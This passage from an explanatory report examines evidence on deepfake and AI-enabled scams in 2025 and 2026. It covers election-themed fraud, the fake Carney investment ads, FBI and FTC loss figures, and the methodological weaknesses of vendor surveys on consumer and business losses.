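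Talarico won, and Javaid (2026) concluded that the ads hadn't swayed voters in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The result alone can't show whether that is true, since Talarico might have won by more without the ads. Republicans also lost heavily in other races. Even if the ads had no effect, that would reveal little about whether a cloned voice can persuade someone to send money.

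### Scams that use the election as a pretext

On October 15, two weeks before the CBS News article, the FBI warned that scammers could exploit the midterms. The FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) describes criminals who use candidates' names, images, logos and slogans to collect donations, sell merchandise or steal personal information. They also use AI to generate realistic voices, images and written messages that seem to come from candidates, campaigns, government bodies or people the victim trusts.

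In a campaign investment pool, the scammer promises a guaranteed return on money given to a candidate, payable after the candidate wins. Victims can supposedly increase their share by recruiting others. The FBI points out that a campaign donation is not an investment and that donors don't get it back.

Other scammers pretend to represent a political action committee (PAC), an organization that raises money to support or oppose candidates, and keep the donations. The FBI advises donors to look up a committee's registration and financial reports with the Federal Election Commission. Some scam PACs do register, so high spending on fundraising, consulting or administration is another warning sign.

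In the remaining, simpler schemes, scammers sell campaign merchandise they never ship, or send a text or email telling people they aren't registered to vote. The link leads to a fake state registration page, where the criminals collect personal details for identity theft and possibly further scams. Voters can check their registration at vote.gov instead.

The FBI does not give the number of cases, the total losses, or an estimate of how many of these scams involve AI. The FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2024 US General Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2024) described the same four schemes without mentioning AI, and none of them requires a deepfake. A cloned voice would probably help most in a request for donations, because recordings of candidates are easy to find, voters are used to recorded campaign messages, and the clip wouldn't have to answer questions.

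The FBI treats these frauds separately from attempts to interfere with voting. In another notice published the same day, the FBI (2026) covered election crimes such as lying about the time or place of voting to keep people from the polls. A deepfake of a candidate would fall under the scam notice if it asked for a donation and under the election crimes notice if it gave the wrong election date.

Some press coverage was less restrained. The word "torrent" in the title of Collins (2026), *FBI warns of torrent of scams and deepfakes*, implies a great volume, which the FBI hadn't claimed.

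### The fake Carney ads in Canada

Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues (2025) documented a scam of this kind in much more detail during Canada's 2025 federal election. In *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI*, they found more than 40 Facebook pages with ads that imitated news outlets and promoted fraudulent investments. Seven deepfake videos showed Prime Minister Mark Carney recommending the investment platforms, typically in what looked like a CBC or CTV news broadcast. The scammers usually asked for about $350 to start.

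The scammers took much of their material from real political news. One fake CBC article copied its title, picture style and quotations from a genuine newspaper column, so readers who searched for a quotation would have found it. Some ads supported Carney against the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. Lavigne and colleagues nevertheless judged that the main aim was money, and they had no evidence that the ads would affect the election result. Similar ads had circulated before the campaign, which suggests that the scammers adapted an existing fraud to an election many people were following.

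In a survey of 2,656 Canadians, 24% said they had seen, in the past month, a post or webpage imitating a news outlet. Of these, 60% said they had recognized it as fake immediately and 40% only later. The question covered imitations with or without deepfakes, and the figures leave out anyone who never realized that what they saw was fake.

Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues report in *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites* that the number of identified pages had risen to 83 within a week. Some of that increase may have come from more searching. Facebook's owner, Meta, removed only about half of the pages, and after it took down the Carney videos, slightly altered versions reappeared. Several of the linked websites showed the fake news only to visitors with Canadian internet addresses, which would have made the scam harder to investigate from abroad.

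Lynn Phaneuf, a retired teacher, lost money after seeing a fake CBC segment in which Carney promoted a cryptocurrency investment (Burleson, 2025, *How Deepfake Scammers Hunt Their Prey*). But the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre told The Record (2025) that it had no data on Carney deepfakes or on deepfakes in general.

Canada's was one of more than 100 national elections due in 2025. In *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, an analysis for the Alan Turing Institute, Stockwell (2025) lists financial scams among the ways people misused AI in that year's elections, along with attempts to lower turnout and more sophisticated disinformation that is harder to debunk. This supports treating election scams as an international problem, but it doesn't establish how large it is.

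### What Check Point counted

The security company Check Point looked for signs that criminals were preparing for fraud before the midterms. Its *2026 U.S. Midterm Election Threat Outlook* (Hess, 2026) reports about 9,500 leaked login credentials in May for ActBlue, a major Democratic fundraising website, and 6,500 for WinRed, its Republican counterpart. Criminals could use these credentials to get into donors' accounts.

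Check Point told PBS News that the credentials came from malware on users' own computers, so these numbers don't mean that anyone broke into the fundraising sites (Landers, 2026, *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats*). Such malware typically collects the passwords saved in a browser, so the stolen data is likely to include logins for any popular website. The individual campaign sites that Check Point sampled had few or no leaked credentials. The thefts put donors at risk, but they don't involve deepfakes.

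Check Point also counted new web addresses, which scammers might use for fake donation or registration pages:

| Period in 2026 | New domains containing "election" | New domains containing "vote" |
|---|---|---|
| January | about 1,300 | about 2,957 |
| April 13 to May 14 | about 1,140 | about 4,010 |

Registrations of domain names containing "vote" rose by 36% between the two periods, while those containing "election" fell by 12%. Hess cautions that registrations don't prove malicious intent. Candidates, local governments and civic groups also need websites.

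In autumn 2020, Check Point was finding about 1,545 new election-related domains a week, according to Computer Weekly (2020). It judged 16% of those created in September to be malicious, according to Global Security Mag's *16% of U.S. Election-related Domains Created in September Were Malicious*. The share could be different in 2026.

Check Point's *The 2026 U.S. Midterms Have a Cyber Problem* (2026) repeated that the volume of registrations doesn't prove intent, then added that security teams know what such domains are "typically used for", beginning with phishing pages. TechRadar's *Over 5,000 malicious domains targeting 2026 US Midterm elections spotted going live* (2026) dropped the caution and called all the domains malicious.

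Election officials were more cautious. Oregon's secretary of state, Tobias Read, told Landers that the registrations were "certainly something to watch" but might be innocent. Kathy Boockvar, who once held the same post in Pennsylvania, found the report consistent with what federal agencies had said but worried that it could frighten voters. Similar suspicions were mistaken before the 2016 election, when the company in charge of ".vote" addresses created several that sent people to their state's genuine registration site and many people believed they were malicious, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight*.

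In April 2026, the Federal Voting Assistance Program, which helps Americans in the military and abroad to vote, warned about fake newsletters with malicious links that had been sent in its name.

### When people doubt what is real

Researchers call one consequence of this suspicion the "liar's dividend." Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as a deepfake. The dismissal works even without proof if it gives supporters a reason not to believe the recording.

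Nate Persily, co-director of the Stanford Law AI Initiative, told Walker that this is a greater danger than people falling for fakes. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University added that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume content is fake until proven otherwise. These are expert judgments, not measurements of how often false denials work. The listening experiment in which people recognized fewer genuine voices in 2026 than in 2021 fits their concern, but it did not involve a political scandal.

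A politician can benefit directly when people doubt a true recording, but a scammer usually needs to be believed, so general suspicion partly hinders fraud. It also harms consumers when they ignore genuine messages, such as a real notice about their voter registration. Scammers who pose as the FBI's complaint center make this worse, because their victims have good reason to hang up when the real FBI calls.

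Fraud can also damage political trust unintentionally. In Canada, some people who commented on the fake investment ads took them for foreign interference, and Lavigne and colleagues thought the ads could harm the credibility of the politicians and news organizations they imitated. Similarly, one of US election officials' main worries about AI content was that it could undermine public trust in elections, according to survey data described in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026).

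### Did election scams increase?

A month after the vote, nobody seems to have published a count of election-themed fraud in the 2026 midterms, with or without deepfakes. Early reviews such as those by Javaid and Deck covered political advertising, where researchers can collect the ads and estimate the spending, but nobody has a comparable archive of scam calls.

Complaints may also arrive late or not at all. Victims of a campaign investment pool had no reason to expect their money until their candidate won, and people who gave to a fake PAC may never learn that the money went to a criminal. The lack of early reports is therefore weak evidence that little fraud occurred.

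Even a clear increase in election scams would have to be compared with other fraud, because scammers who imitate candidates in October may imitate tax officials in April. The FBI received more than 22,300 complaints about AI scams in 2025, a year without a national election, according to FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025*. If election scams mostly replaced other scams, consumers could have seen many more fake candidates without losing more money overall.

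## How much do consumers lose to deepfake scams?

Nobody knows how much money consumers lose to deepfake scams. The closest official figure for the United States is $893 million in 2025, the total losses in complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI. That was 4.3% of losses in all complaints that year. The figure includes scams in which criminals used AI only to write messages, and it leaves out victims who never suspected AI or never complained, so actual losses to deepfakes could be much lower or much higher.

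### The official totals

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, collects reports of consumer fraud of every kind. People reported losing $12.5 billion in 2024, 25% more than the year before. Reported losses rose by about another quarter in 2025, to a record of nearly $16 billion (FTC, 2026). There is no total for 2026 yet.

Investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion, about half of the 2025 losses, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. People lost $3.5 billion to imposter scams. Some of the costliest of these don't need a familiar voice. They begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, that persuades the victim to move money to "protect" it.

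Lois Greisman, an FTC official, said part of the overall increase came from a sharp rise in the number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. Ten thousand such victims would add at least $1 billion, so total losses can grow quickly even if the number of victims doesn't.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center covers only cybercrime but takes complaints from companies as well as individuals. In 2025 it received just over a million complaints with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Business email compromise accounted for about $3 billion of this. Adding the FBI and FTC totals would count some losses twice, because victims can report to both and the FTC's database also includes reports from law enforcement agencies.

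### What the FBI counts as AI-related

The FBI first counted losses to AI-related scams in its 2025 report (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026), so there is no earlier year to compare. The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints, 2.2% of the total. The average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

| Type of fraud | All losses reported to the FBI in 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
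|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other false relationships | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
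| All complaints, including other types | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment scams made up 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI says criminals use AI to generate thousands of chat conversations that look different to each victim, and to fake videos and voices of celebrities or executives endorsing the investment. The FBI doesn't separate the chat messages, which aren't deepfakes, from the fake endorsements.

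The FBI puts losses to "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a loved one in trouble, at just over $5 million. This figure may include scams that didn't use AI, but even if all of them used a cloned voice, they would account for only about 0.6% of AI-related losses. This fits the AARP helpline data, in which scammers posed as family members far less often than as businesses or government agencies.

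The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it contains any reference to AI. The count could therefore include people who lost money on a fake platform that advertised an AI trading program, even if the criminals never used AI. It would leave out victims who never realized that a voice was cloned.

The FBI assigns each complaint a single crime type, but its breakdown of AI-related complaints by type covers only 13,496, with losses of about $799 million. Another 8,868 complaints, with losses of about $95 million, are missing from the breakdown without explanation.

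The FBI argues that the gap between the $632 million in AI-related investment losses and the $8.6 billion in all investment losses shows that many victims don't realize how much AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap would be just as large if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

### Why there is no deepfake total

Victims can report a deepfake only if they notice it, and the listening experiments suggest that many wouldn't. Those who do suspect one may be wrong. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* quotes an X user who got a call in their wife's voice, asking for a credit card number to pay for gas. The wife was at home and drives an electric car. The user guessed that the caller had used a voice filter, but nobody can check because the user didn't record the call.

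Agencies also sort complaints by the scammer's story rather than the technology used. The FBI puts a call from a fake grandchild in the same category as an online romance scam, and the AI label is optional. The FTC doesn't separate investment scams that used deepfakes from those that didn't. At least 13 federal agencies work on scams, each largely on its own, according to *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026), a statement from the GAO, Congress's audit office.

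Many victims never report their losses. The FTC told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that the true cost of fraud in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, nearly 16 times the amount reported. For older adults alone, the FTC (2025) estimated the cost at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method. An estimate for deepfake fraud alone would be even less certain.

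Private estimates are also uncertain. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts 2025 losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That figure and the federation's estimate for all online crime are each about seven times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have scaled up both FBI figures by the same factor. This assumes that victims of AI scams are as likely to report them as victims of other online crimes.

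Some of the larger numbers in circulation don't measure AI fraud. ScamVerify's *1 in 4 Americans Hit by AI Deepfake Voice Scams in 2026* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells scam checks, puts AI-enabled fraud losses at $12.5 billion in 2025. That is 14 times the FBI's figure and the same as the FTC's total for all consumer fraud in 2024.

### The Senate hearing on older Americans

On July 29, 2026, the Senate Special Committee on Aging held a hearing on AI fraud against older people. One witness was Matthew F. Ferraro, a lawyer who had advised the Secretary of Homeland Security on cybersecurity and emerging technology. *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026) describes four kinds of deepfake scam that affect older people: fake advertisements, calls from supposed authorities, imitations of people the victim knows, and romance scams.

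Ferraro told the committee that deepfake fraud had caused more than $200 million in losses in the first quarter of 2025. This appears to be the figure Doppel credited to the World Economic Forum when it announced its quiz. Ferraro traces it to a report by Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection.

Ferraro also cited a forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte that generative AI could help push US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The 2023 figure is almost as large as all the losses reported to the FBI that year, so it can't measure AI fraud alone.

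Another expert whom Ferraro cited said older adults are five times more likely than younger people to lose money in a scam. But people aged 60 and over filed about 25% of the FBI complaints that included an age, which is close to their share of the population. They did lose much more money, an average of $38,500 per complaint, and their total losses rose by 59% in 2025 to $7.7 billion. AARP (2026) lists investment, cryptocurrency, tech support and romance scams as the most damaging.

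Older people filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints, or 14%, but suffered 39% of the losses, about $352 million. They lost an average of about $112,000 per complaint, compared with about $28,000 for everyone else. People aged 17 or younger filed 355 AI-related complaints and lost only about $126,000 in total.

AI-related complaints made up 4.5% of older people's losses, almost the same share as for all ages, so these numbers don't show that AI is an especially large part of fraud against older people. They were somewhat less likely to mention AI in their complaints, perhaps because they encountered it less often or didn't recognize it.

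### A relative in trouble

The earliest case Ferraro knows of in which a scammer cloned a relative's voice is from February 2020. A lawyer in Pennsylvania got a call from what sounded like their son, who said he needed $9,000 for bail. The lawyer nearly wired the money to a person posing as the son's attorney, but stopped when the real son called.

The lawyer believed the voice was an AI clone, but Ferraro doesn't mention any technical confirmation. Cloning a voice took much more audio in 2020 than it does now, so a human impersonator is also possible.

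Criminals ran this scam successfully before voice cloning became easy. McAfee's *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023) reports that victims in Australia lost an average of $5,742 in 2022 to "Hi Mom", a version that used only text messages. McAfee sells antivirus software and identity protection.

### Fake doctors and celebrities

Ferraro calls fake advertisements "broadcast falsity" because the scammer sends the same message to a large audience. The testimony's main example is a July 2026 *New York Times* report on hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers who promote supplements on social media. Many of the ads seem to target older women.

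Viewers, including the retired teacher Lynn Phaneuf, lost money to fake videos of the surgeon David Amron and Canada's prime minister. Those videos were deepfakes in the strict sense because they imitated real people, which the ad with an invented doctor doesn't do.

Official figures are likely to miss many small losses. Someone who wastes $50 on a useless cream probably won't file a complaint with the FBI, and may never learn that the doctor's endorsement was faked. A retirement fund lost to a fake investment is more likely to be counted.

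Ferraro's testimony relies mostly on industry figures for its claims about scale. It doesn't name any consumer who lost money to a deepfake, though Phaneuf's case shows that such people exist.

### Nine in 10 Americans

On October 1, four weeks before the article on deepfakes, CBS News published Megan Cerullo's *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam*. It opened by saying that digital fraud was "skyrocketing" because of AI. The 9-in-10 figure comes from Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report*, published with two nonprofit partners.

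The survey itself is good. The research organization NORC at the University of Chicago interviewed a nationally representative sample of 4,682 US adults from March 13 to April 10, 2026. The margin of error was about two percentage points.

But the question was very broad. Interviewers asked people which types of cyberattack or digital scam attempt they had "ever personally encountered", and 91% chose at least one. The most common answer, at 78%, was an unexpected spam message from a stranger. Almost as many had received an email or text with a suspicious link or attachment.

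Higginbotham (2026) also reported, in *Scams are part of everyday American life*, that about a third of respondents said a scammer had pretended to be someone they knew. Of the scams listed, this is the closest to a scammer using AI to impersonate a relative, but the examples given are a text, an email or a voicemail, so a text from a fake boss would count without any AI. One in five said the latest attempt had used their personal details, which doesn't require AI either.

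Only 17% of Americans had ever lost money in a cyberattack or digital scam, including 7% who got it back. The median loss was $235. In a separate survey of more than 5,100 adults, Gallup found that 24% had been scammed at some point in their adult life, with a median loss of $500.

These medians are far below the FBI's average of $20,699 per complaint. A few very large losses raise an average but barely affect a median, and people who lose their savings have more reason to contact the FBI than people who lose $235. The typical scam victim loses a few hundred dollars, and a small number of victims account for most of the billions lost.

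### The claim that 77% of targets lost money

On October 19, 2026, CaraComp's *Deepfake voice scam news today* claimed that 77% of people who received a cloned voice message lost money. It cited another firm's collection of deepfake statistics, but the figure is more than three years old and comes from the McAfee report that described the "Hi Mom" scam.

A market research company surveyed 7,054 adults online in seven countries for McAfee from April 13 to 19, 2023. Of those surveyed, 10% said they had experienced an AI voice scam, and 15% said someone they knew had. McAfee reported that "77% of all victims lost money."

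McAfee doesn't define "victims" or report how many people answered the question about losses. The denominator is most likely the 10% who said an AI voice scam had happened to them, or about 700 people. Entrepreneur understood it that way, describing the victims as people who had received a message from a voice clone. McAfee's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Voice Scams on the Rise*, also uses the word "victims".

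People who hung up on a suspicious call may not have said that they had "experienced" a scam. If most of those who said yes had fallen for the scam, a high rate of losses among them would be unsurprising and wouldn't mean that a cloned voice succeeds three times out of four.

ScamVerify changes the claim further. It applies the 77% to "those who engaged with the scam", a group McAfee never mentioned, and says one in four Americans has been a target. McAfee's one in four was for all seven countries and included people who only knew someone affected.

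The original answers are hard to take literally. In the United States, 14% of respondents said an AI voice scam had happened to them. If 77% of those had lost money, about 11% of American adults would already have lost money to a cloned voice by April 2023. Three years later, Consumer Reports found that only 17% had ever lost money to *any* cyberattack or digital scam.

In McAfee's *State of the Scamiverse* (2026), one in ten Americans said they had experienced a voice-clone scam, a smaller share than in McAfee's 2023 survey. The share who have ever experienced one shouldn't fall while the technology spreads, so at least one of the surveys is probably unreliable, or the questions differed.

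The 2025 edition of McAfee's *State of the Scamiverse* states that 87% of people targeted by a scam of any kind lost money. In the Consumer Reports survey, fewer than one in five people who had encountered an attempt had lost money. McAfee seems to use "targeted" for a much smaller group than everyone a scammer has contacted.

Online surveys can easily exaggerate rare experiences. If only a few people in a hundred have really had a cloned-voice call, a handful of careless or mistaken answers can make up much of the "yes" group. Respondents also couldn't confirm that the voice was AI. The 2023 report quotes five people describing such calls, taken from comments on an FTC web page, and none describes losing money. These accounts show that many targets don't pay, but they don't disprove the 77% figure, because McAfee chose them to show how people had avoided the scam.

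Ferraro's testimony includes a lower figure from Hiya, a company that sells protection against unwanted calls. In its late-2024 survey, 26% of UK residents said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past year, and 35% of those said they had lost money. That would mean about 9% of UK residents lost money to a cloned voice in a single year, which is also hard to believe.

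## What do company surveys say about business losses?

In a survey published a month before the CBS News report, almost one in five large US companies said a single deepfake incident, confirmed or suspected, had cost them $1 million or more. Other surveys give much lower figures, and official data from the United States and Britain suggest that few companies lose that much. But the official data miss many attacks, so nobody knows how much businesses lose.

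### The Pindrop index

For its 2026 Deepfake Readiness Index, Pindrop, the voice security company that listened in on the West African scam call center, surveyed 250 security leaders at US companies with at least 1,000 employees. Of these, 74% said they "encountered or suspect" a deepfake attack in the past year, according to Pindrop's September 28 press release, which IT Business Net reprinted as *Deepfakes Are Hitting the Enterprise, but 90% Lack Purpose-Built Defenses* (2026).

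Of these, nearly half reported costs of $500,000 or more, and one in four reported $1 million or more from a single incident. The costs include direct losses, repairs and staff time, so a company could report $1 million even if the criminals stole nothing.

The trade press reported some of these figures differently. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) reported that 49% of the companies hit by deepfakes had lost $500,000. In Pindrop's release, 49% is the share that later suffered another cyberattack, such as ransomware. The release gives the share with costs of $500,000 or more only as "nearly half". Both shares could be 49%, but Palmer may have confused them. Palmer also left out "or more", which turns a minimum into an exact amount.

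It is unclear whether the $500,000 refers to one incident. The release uses "from a single incident" only for the $1 million figure, and Pogorelec describes the costs as totals, which could cover several attacks in the same year.

The finding about million-dollar incidents rests on a small number of answers. If 74% of 250 companies had encountered or suspected an attack, that is 185 companies, and a quarter of those is about 46, or 18.5% of everyone surveyed. If the 185 were a random sample, the margin of error on "one in four" would be about six percentage points, so the true share would probably be between 19% and 31%.

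The real uncertainty is larger because the release omits how Pindrop recruited its respondents, and people whose companies have had a deepfake attack may be more willing to answer questions about deepfakes.

The 74% also includes suspected incidents. In the listening experiments, people often mistook genuine voices for fakes, so some of these incidents may have been ordinary phone fraud or genuine calls. On the other hand, security leaders can't report deepfakes that nobody in the company noticed.

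Respondents estimated the costs themselves. If a suspicious call to the help desk came shortly before a ransomware attack, for instance, the security leader had to decide whether to count the whole recovery as a cost of the deepfake. About half of the affected companies had a follow-on attack, so this decision could explain many of the million-dollar answers.

In Pindrop's survey, 93% of respondents were concerned that their organizations weren't prepared for a deepfake attack, and 37% believed that a single attack could put a company like theirs out of business. Yet 74% expected defenses to improve faster than the attacks.

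The claim that 90% lack "purpose-built defenses" refers to tools made specifically to deal with deepfakes, which Pindrop sells. A company that makes its staff confirm every payment request by calling a known phone number would be fairly well protected, but could still be among the 90%.

A survey by SAS and the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, gives some support to the general worry about preparedness. Only 7% of the anti-fraud professionals surveyed thought their organizations were more than moderately prepared for fraud that uses AI, according to SAS's *Study*. Security MEA's *Deepfake Fraud Surges as Only 7% of Organizations Are Truly Prepared* reports that the survey had 713 respondents in eight regions. SAS sells anti-fraud software, but the association represents the people who would have to use it.

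### Why other surveys get different answers

*1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents* (Wilson, 2026), published twelve days before Pindrop's release, describes a survey with a much lower figure. Tandem, which sells compliance software, polled 85 people during its own webinar on deepfakes. One in four, or about 21 people, said their organization had ever experienced a suspected or confirmed "attempt", which may not have caused any financial loss. Several of them could have worked for the same bank. Another 21% of those polled didn't know whether their organization had experienced an attempt.

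*Employee Impersonations Hit 53% of Companies Last Year* (Rowe, 2026) reports on a larger survey by Outtake, which sells protection against online impersonation. The 53% includes any impersonation of an executive or employee, even in an old-fashioned phishing email. When asked about AI impersonation of an executive or brand representative, 47% said they had "already encountered" a confirmed or suspected case. Rowe concludes that AI was behind many of the impersonations. But "already" could refer to any year, so the 47% isn't necessarily part of the 53%.

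Gartner (2025), a research and consulting firm, found that 62% of organizations had experienced a deepfake attack in the past 12 months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses* explains that this included attacks on automated face or voice checks as well as calls to employees. The next year, Poireault (2026) reported in *CISOs Must Update Incident Response Playbooks for Multimodal Deepfakes* that 41% of security leaders had a deepfake incident on an audio call and 36% on a video call. These figures sound much lower because they cover only calls to employees.

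The comparable 2025 figures were 44% for audio and 36% for video, according to a summary on daily.dev. Gartner asked about calls in both years and found no increase, since a three-point difference could easily be chance in surveys of about 300 people. This doesn't fit well with claims that attacks are surging, but a company that received one fake call in 2025 and 50 in 2026 would count the same in both surveys.

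At the low end, Startups Magazine's *1 in 5 Large UK Businesses Hit by AI and Deepfake Attacks* covers a 2025 Databarracks survey in which AI-driven attacks, including deepfakes, had affected 12% of UK businesses and 18% of large organizations.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pindrop, 2026 | 250 security leaders at US companies with 1,000 or more employees | Deepfake attack encountered or suspected in the past year | 74% |
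| Gartner, 2025 | 302 cybersecurity leaders in several world regions | Deepfake attack on employees or automated checks in the past year | 62% |
| Outtake, 2026 | 1,138 people in charge of cybersecurity and fraud | Confirmed or suspected AI impersonation of an executive or brand representative | 47% |
| Gartner, 2026 | 297 senior cybersecurity leaders | Deepfake incident on an employee's audio call in the past year | 41% |
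| Tandem, 2026 | 85 people at a webinar on deepfakes | Suspected or confirmed deepfake, voice clone or AI impersonation attempt | 25% |
| Databarracks, 2025 | UK businesses | Affected by an AI-driven attack in the past year | 12% |

Much of the range probably comes from differences in who answered. Large companies have more employees to call and more money to steal, and their security leaders hear about incidents from every department. The wording also matters, because a company can "encounter" an attack that fails within seconds but would be less likely to describe itself as "affected".

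These differences make it risky to infer a trend from the surveys. Marshall (2024), in *Study*, reports that one in 10 business leaders said their company had faced attempted deepfake fraud. Pindrop's figure of 74% two years later comes from security specialists at big companies and counts suspicions of any deepfake attack, so the two results can't be read as a sevenfold rise.

### What an incident costs

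The *2025 Report* from IRONSCALES, an email security company, states that over half of the organizations surveyed had lost money to deepfake or AI voice fraud in the past year. The average loss was more than $280,000 per incident, and nearly 20% reported losses of $500,000 or more.

Modulate's *The State of Voice-Based Fraud* reports far smaller losses. Modulate, which sells software that analyzes voice calls, worked with the trade publication Banking Dive to survey leaders in banking, fintech, retail and insurance. About three-quarters of them put the average cost of a voice fraud incident at $25,000 or less.

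Both could be accurate, each for a different part of the problem. Contact centers deal with many small attempts to get into customers' accounts, with or without a cloned voice, and these bring down the average. Respondents who are asked about deepfake losses in general are more likely to think of the worst incident they know of.

IBM's 2026 report on the cost of data breaches gives the highest figure, an average of $6 million for AI-driven breaches. That average covers only serious incidents, since in a data breach criminals have already obtained company data. It also includes attacks that used malware and phishing, though deepfake impersonation was the most common type, at 45%.

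The daily.dev summary of Gartner's 2025 survey suggests that few deepfake attacks on companies did serious damage. It reports that 6% of cases ended in business disruption, financial loss or stolen intellectual property. That is hard to reconcile with Pindrop's finding that one in four affected companies had a million-dollar incident, even allowing for companies that suffer several attacks in a year.

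### What the official data show

In 2025 the FBI received 135 complaints about business email compromise that mentioned AI, with losses of about $30 million. The average loss was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all business email compromise complaints. Companies that noticed AI lost more on average, though a larger loss is also more likely to prompt an investigation that finds AI was used.

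These totals are much lower than Pindrop's survey results would suggest. If about 46 of its respondents had each faced costs of at least $1 million, their companies alone would account for at least $46 million, about 1.5 times the FBI's total for the whole country.

Some of the gap between the FBI's and Pindrop's figures comes from what each counts. The FBI says its ransomware loss figures don't normally include lost business, wages or outside repair work, while Pindrop's figures include staff time and repairs. The FBI also puts some deepfake attacks on companies in other categories. For example, it classes job applicants' use of deepfakes in online interviews as employment fraud. These applicants usually want access to the company's network, and the FBI has seen little direct financial loss from them.

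Only 16 ransomware complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, and none of them included a loss. In Pindrop's survey, about 90 of the 250 companies had some kind of follow-on attack after a known or suspected deepfake.

Underreporting explains more of it, because the FBI's AI label depends on victims mentioning AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* argues that the real toll is likely far higher than the official figure. That is very likely true for business email compromise, but it doesn't show how much higher the toll is.

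Britain has official figures that don't depend on complaints. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Home Office, is based on interviews with a representative sample of businesses between August and December 2025. Impersonation of any kind, with or without AI, had affected 12% of businesses in the past year, down from 17% two years earlier.

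The costs were mostly small. Among businesses that had any breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0. About 5% put it at £4,000 or more, while the top 5% of medium and large businesses put it at £10,000 or more. An estimated 3% of all businesses had suffered fraud as a result of a cyberattack, with a median cost of £110.

Most British businesses are very small, so these results can't be compared directly with those of companies that employ thousands. DSIT and the Home Office also warn that very costly incidents are rare and hard to measure in a survey of this size. The survey therefore can't rule out a few enormous thefts, but it suggests that an ordinary business is unlikely to lose six figures to impersonation in a given year.

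The same survey supports the argument that official complaints miss many cases. Only 40% of the affected businesses had told anyone outside the organization about their most disruptive breach. If American companies reported deepfake fraud at that rate, the FBI's $30 million would imply a total of about $76 million. But responses to Pindrop's survey imply costs of at least $1.85 billion a year for every 10,000 companies like those it surveyed, so underreporting would have to be far worse than this to explain the difference.

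Insurance claims would be a useful further check because insurers want evidence before they pay. But claims data would leave out many victims, since only 47% of businesses in the British survey reported having any cyber insurance.

### The case for and against vendor surveys

Pindrop, Tandem and IRONSCALES all sell products against the threats they ask about, so they have an interest in alarming results. Pindrop uses its press release to invite readers to take a "readiness assessment" that produces a score and recommended next steps. A vendor can get a worrying result without inventing answers, by asking about suspicions, adding staff time to the losses, or putting the most striking percentage in the headline.

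Journalists then repeat the percentage without the survey's wording. Wilson's headline presented Tandem's poll as a finding about "financial institutions", although a few dozen webinar attendees can't represent thousands of banks and credit unions.

It is sensible for vendors to survey security leaders because they know about attacks that official data miss. A company that stops a fake call has little reason to tell the police, and one that loses money may prefer to keep it quiet. Not all the surveys come from companies that sell detection tools. Gartner mainly sells research and advice, and its figures for deepfake calls are still around 40%.

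Vendors also have evidence that doesn't depend on survey respondents' memories. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Voice and Virtual Meeting Fraud Surges 1000%+* covers a Pindrop report, based on the company's own data, which found that AI-enabled fraud rose by 1,210% during 2025, while other fraud rose by 195%. In its September release, Pindrop reported that AI-driven attacks increased by 1,680% from the end of 2024 to June 2026.

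The 1,210% increase Pindrop reported is about a 13-fold rise, but it means little without the starting number. If one call in 100,000 had used a synthetic voice at first, the rise would bring that to about 13 in 100,000. The count also depends on how often Pindrop's software mistakes a genuine caller for a fake, and on whether the software got better at finding fakes during the year.

BetaNews' *Deepfakes pose growing fraud risk to contact centers* describes a Pindrop warranty that reimburses customers for synthetic voice fraud its products fail to detect, so the company has a financial stake in catching fakes. The total paid out under the warranty would be better evidence of losses than the index, because each payment would correspond to an actual fraud.

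### The $40 billion forecast

The largest figure in circulation, the $40 billion that Ferraro cited to the Senate committee, is a forecast of US fraud losses in 2027 rather than a survey result. Deloitte staff produced it in 2024. They scored each of the 26 types of fraud in the FBI's statistics by how much generative AI could increase it, then assumed growth rates for each type in conservative, base and aggressive scenarios.

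The $40 billion figure appears to be the aggressive scenario. Biometric Update reports a conservative forecast of about $22 billion, and The Daily Hodl (2024) reports a base case of $30 billion.

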